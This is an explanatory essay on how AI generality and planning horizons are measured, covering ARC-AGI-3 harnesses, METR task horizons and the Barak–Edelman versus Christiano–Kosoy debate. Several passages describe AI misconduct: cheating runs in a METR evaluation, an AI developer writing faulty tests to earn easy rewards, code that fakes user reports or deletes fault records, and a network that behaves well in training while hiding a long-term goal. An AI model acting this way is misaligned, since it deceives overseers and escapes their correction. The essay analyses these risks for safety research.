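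*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions at each step. Nobody tells it which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win. It has to explore, build a model of how the game works, decide what the goal probably is, and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that people share, so knowing facts about history or law helps a player little.

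The score depends on how many actions the agent takes, which stands in for Chollet's "experience". ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who finished it. A score of 100% means that an agent completed every level in no more actions than the median for that level. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

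Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it.

That software, called a harness, determines which tools a model can use, what information carries over between requests, and how much of a long history the model receives, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward its own notes. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, well above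 its best result on the standard harness.

Astra also learned from little experience within each game. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games.

Later models show the same gap between harnesses. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the newer figures:

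| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2%. On ARC Prize's *Results* page, it scores 97.72% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, both presumably with adapters. The harness can therefore change which model ranks first, much as the reference machine did for Legg and Hutter's measure.

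### Where the system ends

The Next Web's headline credits Astra's 99.9% to the harness, and OpenAI's experiments in July show why a harness can affect scores so much. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

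But a similar change raised Astra's score to nearly 100%. The two results come from different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but most of the difference between 38% and 99% is surely due to the models. The adapter gives no hints about any game and keeps what the model has already thought. A person who lost their memory between moves would also play badly, so it seems fair to count the memory as part of the system.

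Other harnesses contribute more. Zeng and colleagues built Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games and a pair of Claude models scored 98.98%, with no change to any model's weights (the adjustable numbers in its network). These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Schema also includes a good method, devised by people, for games of this kind. On Chollet's definition, that method is a prior, and the people who supplied it deserve some of the credit. Still, they supplied it once for the whole set of games, and the models worked out each game's rules themselves.

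A system can do all its learning outside its network. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) presents an agent that writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts into files, and rereads them as it plays. Nobody trained its weights on the test games, yet its best version scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. If we counted only the network as the system, the agent would seem to have learned nothing. AlphaZero, by contrast, stores everything it learned in its weights.

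The relevant system for judging what an AI could do in the world is the model with the best harness that someone could readily attach to it. ARC Prize uses a standard harness because it wants to compare models under identical conditions and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games without special help.

Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 do not establish that a model can learn anything a person can. The test counts actions within each game but not what the model learned in training, which Chollet's definition would count against it as priors. So Joscha Bach's complaint about systems that first have to read the entire internet still applies, although people also bring years of childhood experience to the games. ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals and lack the complexity of the real world. In *Hot take on GPT-6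 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was impressed by the model's ability to build symbolic models of unfamiliar games but said the key question was how robust that ability is.

Some evidence from ordinary work supports that caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Work tasks require much besides learning, so the failures do not show exactly what the models lack. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027 to assess whether systems can invent new ideas.

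### Whether people are general

ARC Prize uses people as the standard of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that people are specialists too. Evolution fitted them for survival in the physical world, so they find walking easy and chess hard, whereas for computers chess is much easier than walking. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult. Some animals can navigate by echoes, which people do poorly. On this view, it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then treat people as the example of it.

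Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, propose a different goal, superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system with it could learn to exceed people at anything important they do, and could also fill gaps by doing tasks that people can't. The group would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, because measuring performance requires an ever-growing list of benchmarks.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That seems correct, but by this standard no physical system would be general, and the word could not be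 used to distinguish one system from another.

The chess example suggests a better reply. People built and programmed chess computers that they could never beat, and people who cannot find their way by echoes built sonar. A species that makes tools to overcome its limits can do a much wider range of things than its members can do unaided. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern. In a world with regular laws, one learner can be better than another at most of the problems that come up.

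People are therefore more general than AlphaZero, but not general in an absolute sense. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human abilities set no upper limit, and that an AI could be very powerful while lacking some of them.

### The five cases

The trajectory planner learns nothing. If a new probe has an unusual kind of engine, an engineer has to change the software, so the planner is as narrow by this criterion as by breadth of performance.

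AlphaZero's trained networks are equally narrow, and its learning algorithm is general only across a family of board games.

A system can learn constantly and still be narrow. A trading system might retrain itself every night on the latest prices, but all of that learning stays within one domain. Its engineers would probably have to modify it before it could trade something as different as electricity.

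The language model answering one question looks much less general when breadth means the ability to learn new domains than it did before. It can read the rules of an invented card game in the request and apply them in its reply, which is a form of learning, but it cannot try anything out and retains nothing afterwards. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that this narrowness comes from how people use the model, because a model with the same weights may learn unfamiliar games quickly if given many turns and a memory.

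An agent that runs a company has to keep learning, because customers, staff and competitors will do things that nobody prepared it for. If it adapts without help, it is general by this criterion. If engineers rewrite its instructions whenever the company enters a new market, they are doing much of the adapting.

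## Planning horizon and the different things it can mean

A system can know thousands of subjects and learn new ones quickly without ever planning beyond its current task. Some writers consider planning horizon more important than breadth, and treat a system as limited if it plans only a short way ahead, however much it can do in that time. But "planning horizon" can refer to three different spans, which often differ for the same system.

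### Goal, task and training horizons

A system's goal horizon is how far in the future its target outcomes lie. A chess program acts to win the current game, while a program that invests a young worker's pension savings acts for an outcome forty years away.

A system's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need rather than the time the system takes. If a programmer needs a week to repair a piece of software and an AI agent usually does it in an hour, the agent's task horizon for this kind of work is about a week.

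The training horizon is the span of actions and consequences over which developers reward a system during training. A developer who scores each sentence of a report uses a shorter training horizon than one who scores the finished report as a whole.

The pension program has a long goal horizon but a very short task horizon, because its monthly job of moving money into a few funds would take a person minutes. The repair agent can do work that would take a person a week, but it reaches its goal, software that passes its tests, within an hour. The training horizon can differ from both. Rewarding the pension program for real outcomes would mean waiting forty years, thousands of times over, so its developers would have to use old price records or much shorter periods. Whether a short training horizon also keeps a system's goal horizon short is disputed.

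### Discounting

In reinforcement learning, developers often set the training horizon with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), which is a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm then trains the agent to maximise this sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. Each further step multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away for about 0.7%.

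The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, an agent should give up a reward now for one 500 steps away if the later reward is more than about 152 times as large.

Steps also have no fixed length. A hundred steps last one second for a trading program that acts every hundredth of a second, and 25 years for an agent that makes one decision a quarter. One can therefore learn little about a system from its discount factor without also knowing how often the system acts.

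Some systems don't need discounting because their tasks end. In AlphaZero's training, an early move counts as much as a late one, so the training horizon is a whole game.

### Short-term and long-term AI

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman divide AI systems into short-term and long-term by the horizon of their goals. They argue that people assisted by short-term AI could hold their own against a hostile long-term AI, so it matters greatly which systems belong in each category.

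By one definition, an agent has a certain goal if pursuing it is the simplest explanation of what the agent has done. For example, chess experts often cannot see why AlphaZero makes a move, but by the end of the game they can usually tell what the move was for.

A goal is long-term, in their sense, if its horizon is similar to that of taking over the world and killing everyone. They measure horizon by time, complexity and the number of agents involved. A takeover might require setting up many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. Other long-term goals include finding a strategy that maximises a company's market value over the next decade, or a country's GDP over the next generation. Their short-term goals include winning a chess game, writing software to a specification, choosing shares today for the best return next week, and designing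 a cheap bridge that can carry a given amount of traffic.

Barak and Edelman treat the bridge as a short-term product, although it has to stand for a century, because engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. People can judge a design, a program or a scientific paper on its own merits when it is finished, but nobody can assess a company's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. The distinction between short-term and long-term therefore seems to depend mostly on whether people can evaluate the work when it is finished, and less on distance in time. Whether they can do so depends on their tools. If someone could simulate a market as reliably as engineers simulate a bridge, a ten-year strategy would become a short-term product.

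A task can also be long on one of the three scales and short on another. A national election campaign lasts months and involves millions of people, while a route to Saturn takes years but involves almost nobody whose behaviour the planner must predict. Barak and Edelman do not explain how to weigh the scales against each other. They probably don't need to for a takeover, which is long on all three, but many ordinary jobs are long on only some.

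A reader who commented on the essay doubted its examples, arguing that scientists follow long programmes while many companies care mainly about the next quarter and many politicians about the next election. The reader cited Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, whose value was not obvious until Grigori Perelman completed the proof. This is a good objection to sorting by profession, but a weaker one to the definition itself, which can count Hamilton's outline as long-term and a company's quarterly target as short-term.

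### Explaining a strategy by short-term metrics

Barak and Edelman also contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser can explain how a decision would improve something measurable, such as how selling a product at a loss would increase market share. The chief executive follows a strategy that has no short explanation and succeeds only if people keep trusting it.

In a later exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI safety, Barak turned this contrast into a test. The test starts with a list of short-term metrics, such as revenue and market share. People can evaluate these with the information available soon after an action, and the metrics may correlate with later success. A strategy is purely long-term if no combination of these metrics explains it.

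The test works only if the metrics are limited in some way. The AlphaZero network's estimate of who is winning is available immediately, so it could count as a short-term metric. A queen sacrifice that looks terrible by piece count may look excellent by that estimate. If metrics can be this elaborate, almost any strategy becomes "short-term". In the extreme case, a metric could award a point whenever the agent does what the strategy prescribes.

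Kosoy thought the right way to make the test rigorous was to use algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest descriptions, which Legg and Hutter's measure also uses. This would address the problem, because the contrived metric has to contain the whole strategy and so has a very long description. One could call a strategy long-term if every set of short-term metrics that explains it is about as complex as the strategy itself. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody could calculate this exactly, and someone would still have to decide how soon "short-term" is. But the idea captures the worry about the AI chief executive, that people could not check its reasoning with any measure simple enough to understand.

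### Generality within a time limit

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, includes time in his definition of generality. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI has to beat them at recognising objects in pictures, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and knowing what happens when someone pushes a string. For a 1-month AGI, the tasks include founding a startup and writing a new operating system.

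According to the explainer *What is the t-AGI framework?*, a 1-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because most longer projects can be split into parts that take less than a year. Critics have answered that finding the right parts is often the hardest step in mathematics. An extremely fast system that reasons like an average undergraduate might do a year's worth of mathematics, but perhaps not fifty years' worth.

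The explainer also describes an extension, (t,n)-AGI, which is a system that beats n experts working together for time t. The explainer rated the systems of mid-2025 as 1-minute AGIs approaching the one-hour level.

Ngo's definition requires both breadth and task length, and a system can fall short on either. A model that can do a month's worth of programming but can't judge a picture as well as a person glancing at it may not even be a 1-second AGI. A t-AGI also doesn't need to have distant goals. For example, an AI may write software better than an expert hired for a month while aiming only to deliver that software.

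### How METR measures task horizon

The best-known measurements of task horizon appear in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score.

To find out how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, this mean is two hours. Where no reliable times exist, the organisation uses estimates. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve, called a logistic curve, that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as

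P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

P is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. H is the 50% task horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The measured horizon depends heavily on the success threshold. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, but the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. The same curve predicts 26% success on eight-hour tasks, and 99% success only on tasks of about half a minute. The last figure is an extrapolation. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

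METR compares a task horizon of two hours to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in that time without knowing the project. It does not mean that an agent can run by itself for two hours, or that it can do everything an employee does in that time. METR found similar growth in other kinds of work but very different absolute horizons, and expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. A model therefore has a separate task horizon for each domain, and the headline figure is for software tasks.

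### The trend from 2019 to 2026

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Growth in horizons then sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which used an enlarged set of tasks released in January 2026. The estimates also became much less certain. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and adds that only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

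In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Model | Year of release | 50% task horizon |
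|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

Had the original trend continued from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best models of September 2026 would have reached only about five hours.

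The trend seems more reliable than any single entry in the table. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which the usual method ignores, raised the horizons by 28–47%. Human times are least well supported for long tasks, since METR had measured them for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January set.

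Cheating can distort a result even more. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard software. R&D World reported that the horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

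It is also unclear whether each tenfold increase in task length is equally hard for AI to achieve. The logistic curve assumes so, because it depends only on the ratio of t to H. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and recalculated the results for 26 AI systems. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

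A larger dispute is about the kind of task. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well AI handles work inside their own companies, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares them with estimates based on METR's chart. For the best models on 1 September, it derives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours from the chart. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is a projection from another index of model ability, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but a gap this large is hard to explain by projection alone. Work inside a company often depends on things nobody wrote down, whereas METR's original tasks are self-contained. METR itself had found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

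The results of the open-ended tasks in the November update support the same conclusion. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Most of the growth in task horizon has thus been measured on work that a program can check when it is finished. In Barak and Edelman's terms, this is growth in what short-term AI can do. It gives people much more powerful tools, but it is weak evidence that any system can devise a good ten-year strategy.

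### Step accuracy and task length

A simple model explains how horizons can grow so fast. Suppose a task consists of n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. To find the longest task that the agent completes with success rate s, one sets pⁿ equal to s and takes logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(p) = ln(s). The task horizon in steps is therefore

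H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step, p | Horizon at s = 0.5 | Horizon at s = 0.8 | Horizon at s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon. An improvement in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look tiny on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon ten times longer.

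The model predicts that the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon, whatever the value of p, but for GPT-5 the ratio was 5.5. It also implies that each attempt at a task near the 50% horizon has about an even chance of success. But METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many failures must therefore come from particular things GPT-5 cannot do, rather than from random slips that build up over time.

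Agents can also notice mistakes and correct them. An agent that is right on 99% of steps and repairs nine out of ten errors has an effective accuracy of 99.9%, so its 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. How many errors it can repair depends on how quickly they show. A computer can reject a faulty line of a proof within seconds, but a company may take a year to discover that it hired the wrong manager. This may partly explain why models do so much better at programming than at tasks that require judgement.

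The same arithmetic applies to training over long horizons. Barak and Edelman consider an agent that receives a reward only after H steps and may reach a dead end at any step. If the risk is 1% per step and H is 1,000, only about one attempt in 23,000 reaches the reward, so the agent rarely receives any signal to learn from. AlphaZero could still be trained because a program can restart a game freely, but a company cannot rerun a year with a different strategy.

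### A planner that looks decades ahead

Suppose a space agency wants to send a probe on a thirty-year flight to the outer solar system. The software that plans the trajectory has a goal horizon of decades, longer than that of most chief executives. Its task horizon is much shorter, because a team of engineers could presumably do the calculation by hand in months or years. If programmers wrote the software without machine learning, it has no training horizon.

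A long goal horizon does not make a system general. If it did, the probe's route planner would be more general than GPT-6 Astra answering a question, which is absurd. Barak and Edelman avoid this result by treating the route like a bridge design, because planets do not react to the probe and engineers can check the route before launch. A long goal horizon is therefore little evidence of danger unless the system also has to deal with other agents, or at least with surroundings that nobody can calculate in advance.

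### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem is harder to classify by planning horizon. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the result in 88 hours, although mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades. The agents' combined time was about 880,000 hours, or roughly a century.

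None of these figures is the task horizon. The machines took eighty-eight hours, but METR counts only the time a skilled person would need. The century doesn't qualify either, because a task has to be a single unit of work that can't easily be split up. Solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If the 10,000 agents mostly tried separate ideas and one idea worked, the task is only as long as that line of work. If they built on each other's partial results, it could be far longer.

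The standard method cannot supply a human time either, because it averages the times of people who succeeded, and nobody had. An estimate would depend on the starting point, since a mathematician might need a lifetime if they had to find the right approach but only a year if they already knew it. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the approach after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reported that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents completed a shorter task than the age of the problem suggests, though surely still a long one. The (t,n) version of Ngo's definition fits the case better, since one can at least ask how large a group of experts the agents outperformed and for how long.

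The goal horizon is much easier to determine. The agents worked towards a proof that existed after four days, and a computer could check it without waiting for anything to happen in the world. Under Barak and Edelman's definition this is short-term AI, and so narrow in its goal horizon, even though it solved a problem that people had failed to solve for generations. The number of agents does not change that, because they all shared the same goal, and Barak and Edelman are concerned with other agents whose behaviour is hard to predict.

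### The five cases

| Case | Goal horizon | Task horizon | Training horizon | Barak and Edelman's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | End of the game | One game | One game | Short-term |
| Trajectory planner | Years or decades | Months or more by hand | None | Short-term |
| Language model answering one question | End of the reply | Minutes to hours | One word up to a whole reply | Short-term |
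| Automated trading system | Moments to days | Minutes for most decisions | Probably days at most | Short-term |
| Agent that runs a company | Years | Years, if it succeeds | Much shorter than its goals | Long-term |

The entries for task horizon are rough because nobody has measured these systems the way METR measures coding agents. The language model's training horizon depends on the stage of training. Developers first reward it for predicting the next word or part of a word, and later for whole answers. Developers also train some models on much longer tasks, even if a user then asks them only one question.

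The trading system is short-term because each trade soon shows a profit or loss, and Barak and Edelman explicitly count systems that execute trades as short-term. But it competes with thousands of other programs and people, so it is long on one of their three scales. If its owners let it build a dominant position in a market over several years, it would become long-term while still taking the same kind of action.

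The agent that runs a company is the only one of the five that is clearly long-term, and even that depends on how it works. If it runs the company for a decade by meeting a revenue target each quarter, its strategy would count as short-term under Barak's test, since a simple metric explains everything it does, and a board could dismiss it after one bad quarter. If it accepts years of losses for a plan that nobody else can evaluate, the board has to decide whether to trust it long before it sees the results.

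## Whether systems trained on short tasks keep short-term goals

Barak and Edelman's definition sorts systems by their goals, but developers set only the training. If a system trained on short tasks can come to pursue distant outcomes, calling it short-term AI doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave later. Barak and Edelman think training on short tasks is unlikely to produce such long-term goals reliably. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Vanessa Kosoy disagreed in a discussion on LessWrong. Later experiments have tested parts of the dispute.

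### Why developers might train on short tasks

Training on long tasks is inefficient because an agent rewarded only at the end will rarely get there if any step can lead to a dead end. Barak and Edelman conclude that developers will train powerful systems on objectives that depend on only a short span of output. Their standard example is a language model scored on each next-word prediction.

A model trained on short tasks might still learn to plan on the job. Barak and Edelman doubt that this would change the model much, because it would see far more data in training. They estimate that a worker takes in about two million words and word fragments a year, while future models would train on a trillion. They equate this with five million years of work. Their own numbers give 500,000 years, which still supports their point.

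Barak added in the discussion that training has to evaluate the objective roughly once for each parameter in the network. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 100 billion evaluations, which is feasible only if each one covers a short exchange. In *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*, he observes that reinforcement learning needs more special tricks as the horizon grows. He thought the most efficient horizon might stay for a long time far below what a takeover requires.

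Christiano accepted a weaker version of this claim, that short training makes it harder for a system to master skills that only long experience can test. But a model that predicts the next word learns a lot about how events unfold over months and years, because people write about them. He expected that a little further training could get such a model to pursue a distant goal, even if it planned no better than a person.

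### How long the training tasks are now

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, when reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in games. In *MONA* (January 2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues described language-model systems as increasingly trained with multi-step reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, gets the result and acts again. Developers seldom publish how long these training tasks are. METR's measurements don't show this either, since a model that completes work that would take a person a week may have learned the skills on much shorter tasks.

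The argument about dead ends is also weaker for software than for most other work. Developers can reset a coding environment as easily as a game of chess, and an agent may need only hours for a job that takes a person a week. Tests of separate parts of the program can supply rewards before the whole job is finished. A company's ten-year strategy has none of these advantages, so the premise still looks strong for the tasks that Barak and Edelman call long-term.

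Barak predicted that long-running systems would consist of pieces that each make progress people can understand. For example, a self-driving car would cross the United States as a series of short drives. Nobody would train it on repeated trips from New York to Los Angeles, rewarding it only on arrival.

### The software developer and the word "blah"

Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training will consistently produce a long-term goal only if that goal is correlated with the training objective or causally related to it. They reason that one can model a trained system as maximising its training objective.

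One of Barak and Edelman's examples is an AI software developer that receives a task and some tests, and earns a reward if its code passes. Once in use, it also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low score on that task, and then collect easy rewards on every later one. Barak and Edelman think this worry is unfounded, because the system learned in training to maximise the reward for each task separately, not the total across tasks it creates for itself.

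A language model could in principle play a similar trick by repeating the word "blah". The first few repetitions are very surprising and score badly, but after ten or so the next "blah" is easy to predict. Suppose the score for each word is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If ordinary text averages 5% per word, the two strategies compare as follows over 1,000 words:

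| Text | Calculation | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 1,000 × ln(0.05) | −2,996 |
| "Blah" throughout, with the first ten at 0.01% each and the rest at 99% | 10 × ln(0.0001) + 990 × ln(0.99) | −102 |

A model that maximised its total score over its own output would therefore write "blah" forever. GPT-3 does not, because its training rewarded it for predicting one word at a time in text that people had written.

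The example shows that a model need not pursue the sum of its rewards when developers score each word separately. It is weaker evidence about distant goals in general, because GPT-3's output never affected what came next in its training, so repetition could not have raised its score. The critics also reject the assumption behind both examples. Training selects for behaviour that scores well, and systems with quite different goals can behave the same way while being scored.

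### Training against tampering that people discover later

Christiano described two ways in which short-term training could produce long-term goals. In the first, a company wants an AI to write good code. The company can judge the code by reading it and the AI's explanation, or by running it and watching what happens during the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, so competition will push companies towards rewarding results.

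However, rewarding results favours any code that looks good during that hour, and some of it may fake user reports or delete records of faults. The AI is still short-term, since everything it aims at happens within the hour. Weeks later the company discovers some of the tampering, perhaps by talking to users directly, and trains the AI against those examples. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that people will discover. In the second case, it now acts with a view to what people will find out weeks later, so the company has lengthened the AI's goal horizon while trying to repair a short-term fault.

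The same thing could happen without any training on the bad examples. If 5% of systems had long-term goals and the other 95% kept getting caught in short-term tampering, companies would keep the 5%. Christiano roughly guessed that there was a 40% chance tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using the methods of the time.

Edelman, who commented as benedelman, objected that companies would have to ignore the danger Christiano was describing. He compared a misaligned AI to shoddy accounting, which exposes the company to serious risk. He also argued that tampering would have to stay hidden almost perfectly, and he expected some of the damage to show. Christiano agreed that it would, but worried that companies would respond with more training, because that quickly removes any fault common enough to cost money.

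Barak proposed keeping training and use apart. The AI would start a job with the equivalent of thousands of years of experience and learn nothing from how the job turned out. Separate AI systems would propose features, write the code and test it, each with its own measurable target. Christiano liked the division of labour but doubted that it would be enough if the systems knew far more than their supervisors. He compared this to laypeople managing senior software engineers who care only about looking good that day. Barak's proposal does block this route to long-term goals, as long as companies don't retrain deployed systems when they misbehave, even though retraining would be an easy fix.

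### Long-term goals that survive training

In Christiano's other mechanism, which requires no tampering, a network acquires a long-term goal during training. Training adjusts the network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly it performs. If the network understands its situation, it has a reason to perform well, because poor performance would lead training to change its goal. A very wide range of long-term goals would therefore produce excellent performance, while the only short-term goal that would do so is keeping the loss low. Both kinds of goal lead to the same behaviour, so developers could not tell them apart by watching the system during training. Christiano put the chance of this becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes at about 25%.

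Edelman called the story speculative but plausible and gave some reasons to doubt it. A system with a distant goal has to reason that it should perform well on the current task, whereas a system that aims only at the task can learn to perform well directly from a huge number of examples, so training may well favour the second. If the goal sits in a separate part of the network, developers might also penalise distant goals there, though Christiano asked what such a penalty would look like.

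Edelman's most important point is that Christiano's mechanism would have to work nearly every time to defeat his and Barak's argument, which needs only some powerful systems to keep short-term goals. Christiano agreed that it would be much less dangerous if a few systems developed long-term goals than if all of them did, but people might be unable to tell which ones had. That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use short-term AI as a defence, because a collection of tools is hard to rely on if one in ten has a hidden long-term goal and nobody knows which.

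Barak asked how a system would acquire long-term goals. Kosoy answered with the precedent of evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but produced people with many preferences unrelated to it. Similarly, training that selects for short-term success might produce an agent that treats this success as a means to something else. If the agent could tell training from use, it could behave as expected in training and differently afterwards. Barak called it a "very interesting technical question" whether a long-term planner could emerge from short-term training, and then turned to how to define the terms.

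The comparison with evolution is good evidence that learned goals can differ from the objective that produced them, but weaker evidence that they can have a longer horizon than that objective. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction over whole lifetimes, and to some extent the success of grandchildren, so it favoured ancestors who stored food and planned for winter. A language model trained on single answers has not been comparably rewarded for foresight, though its training data includes a great deal of text about people who plan.

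### Extracting short-term parts

Even if powerful systems turn out to have long-term goals, people might be able to take useful short-term parts out of them. Barak and Edelman point to research that identifies meaningful components inside neural networks, and to the chess program Stockfish, which uses ideas from AlphaZero and now beats AlphaZero-style programs. They add that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it. Quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, but undergraduates can learn it, so a complex system might be able to explain its results to a much simpler one.

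Christiano did not think Stockfish was a successful example of extraction. He knew of no convincing case and could not see how to do it even in principle. Edelman conceded that it was "more likely than not to be extremely hard". Barak called it an open question but thought it might not matter much, because developers would start with short-term training and would mainly have to keep long-term goals from developing by accident.

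### An agent in a sealed room

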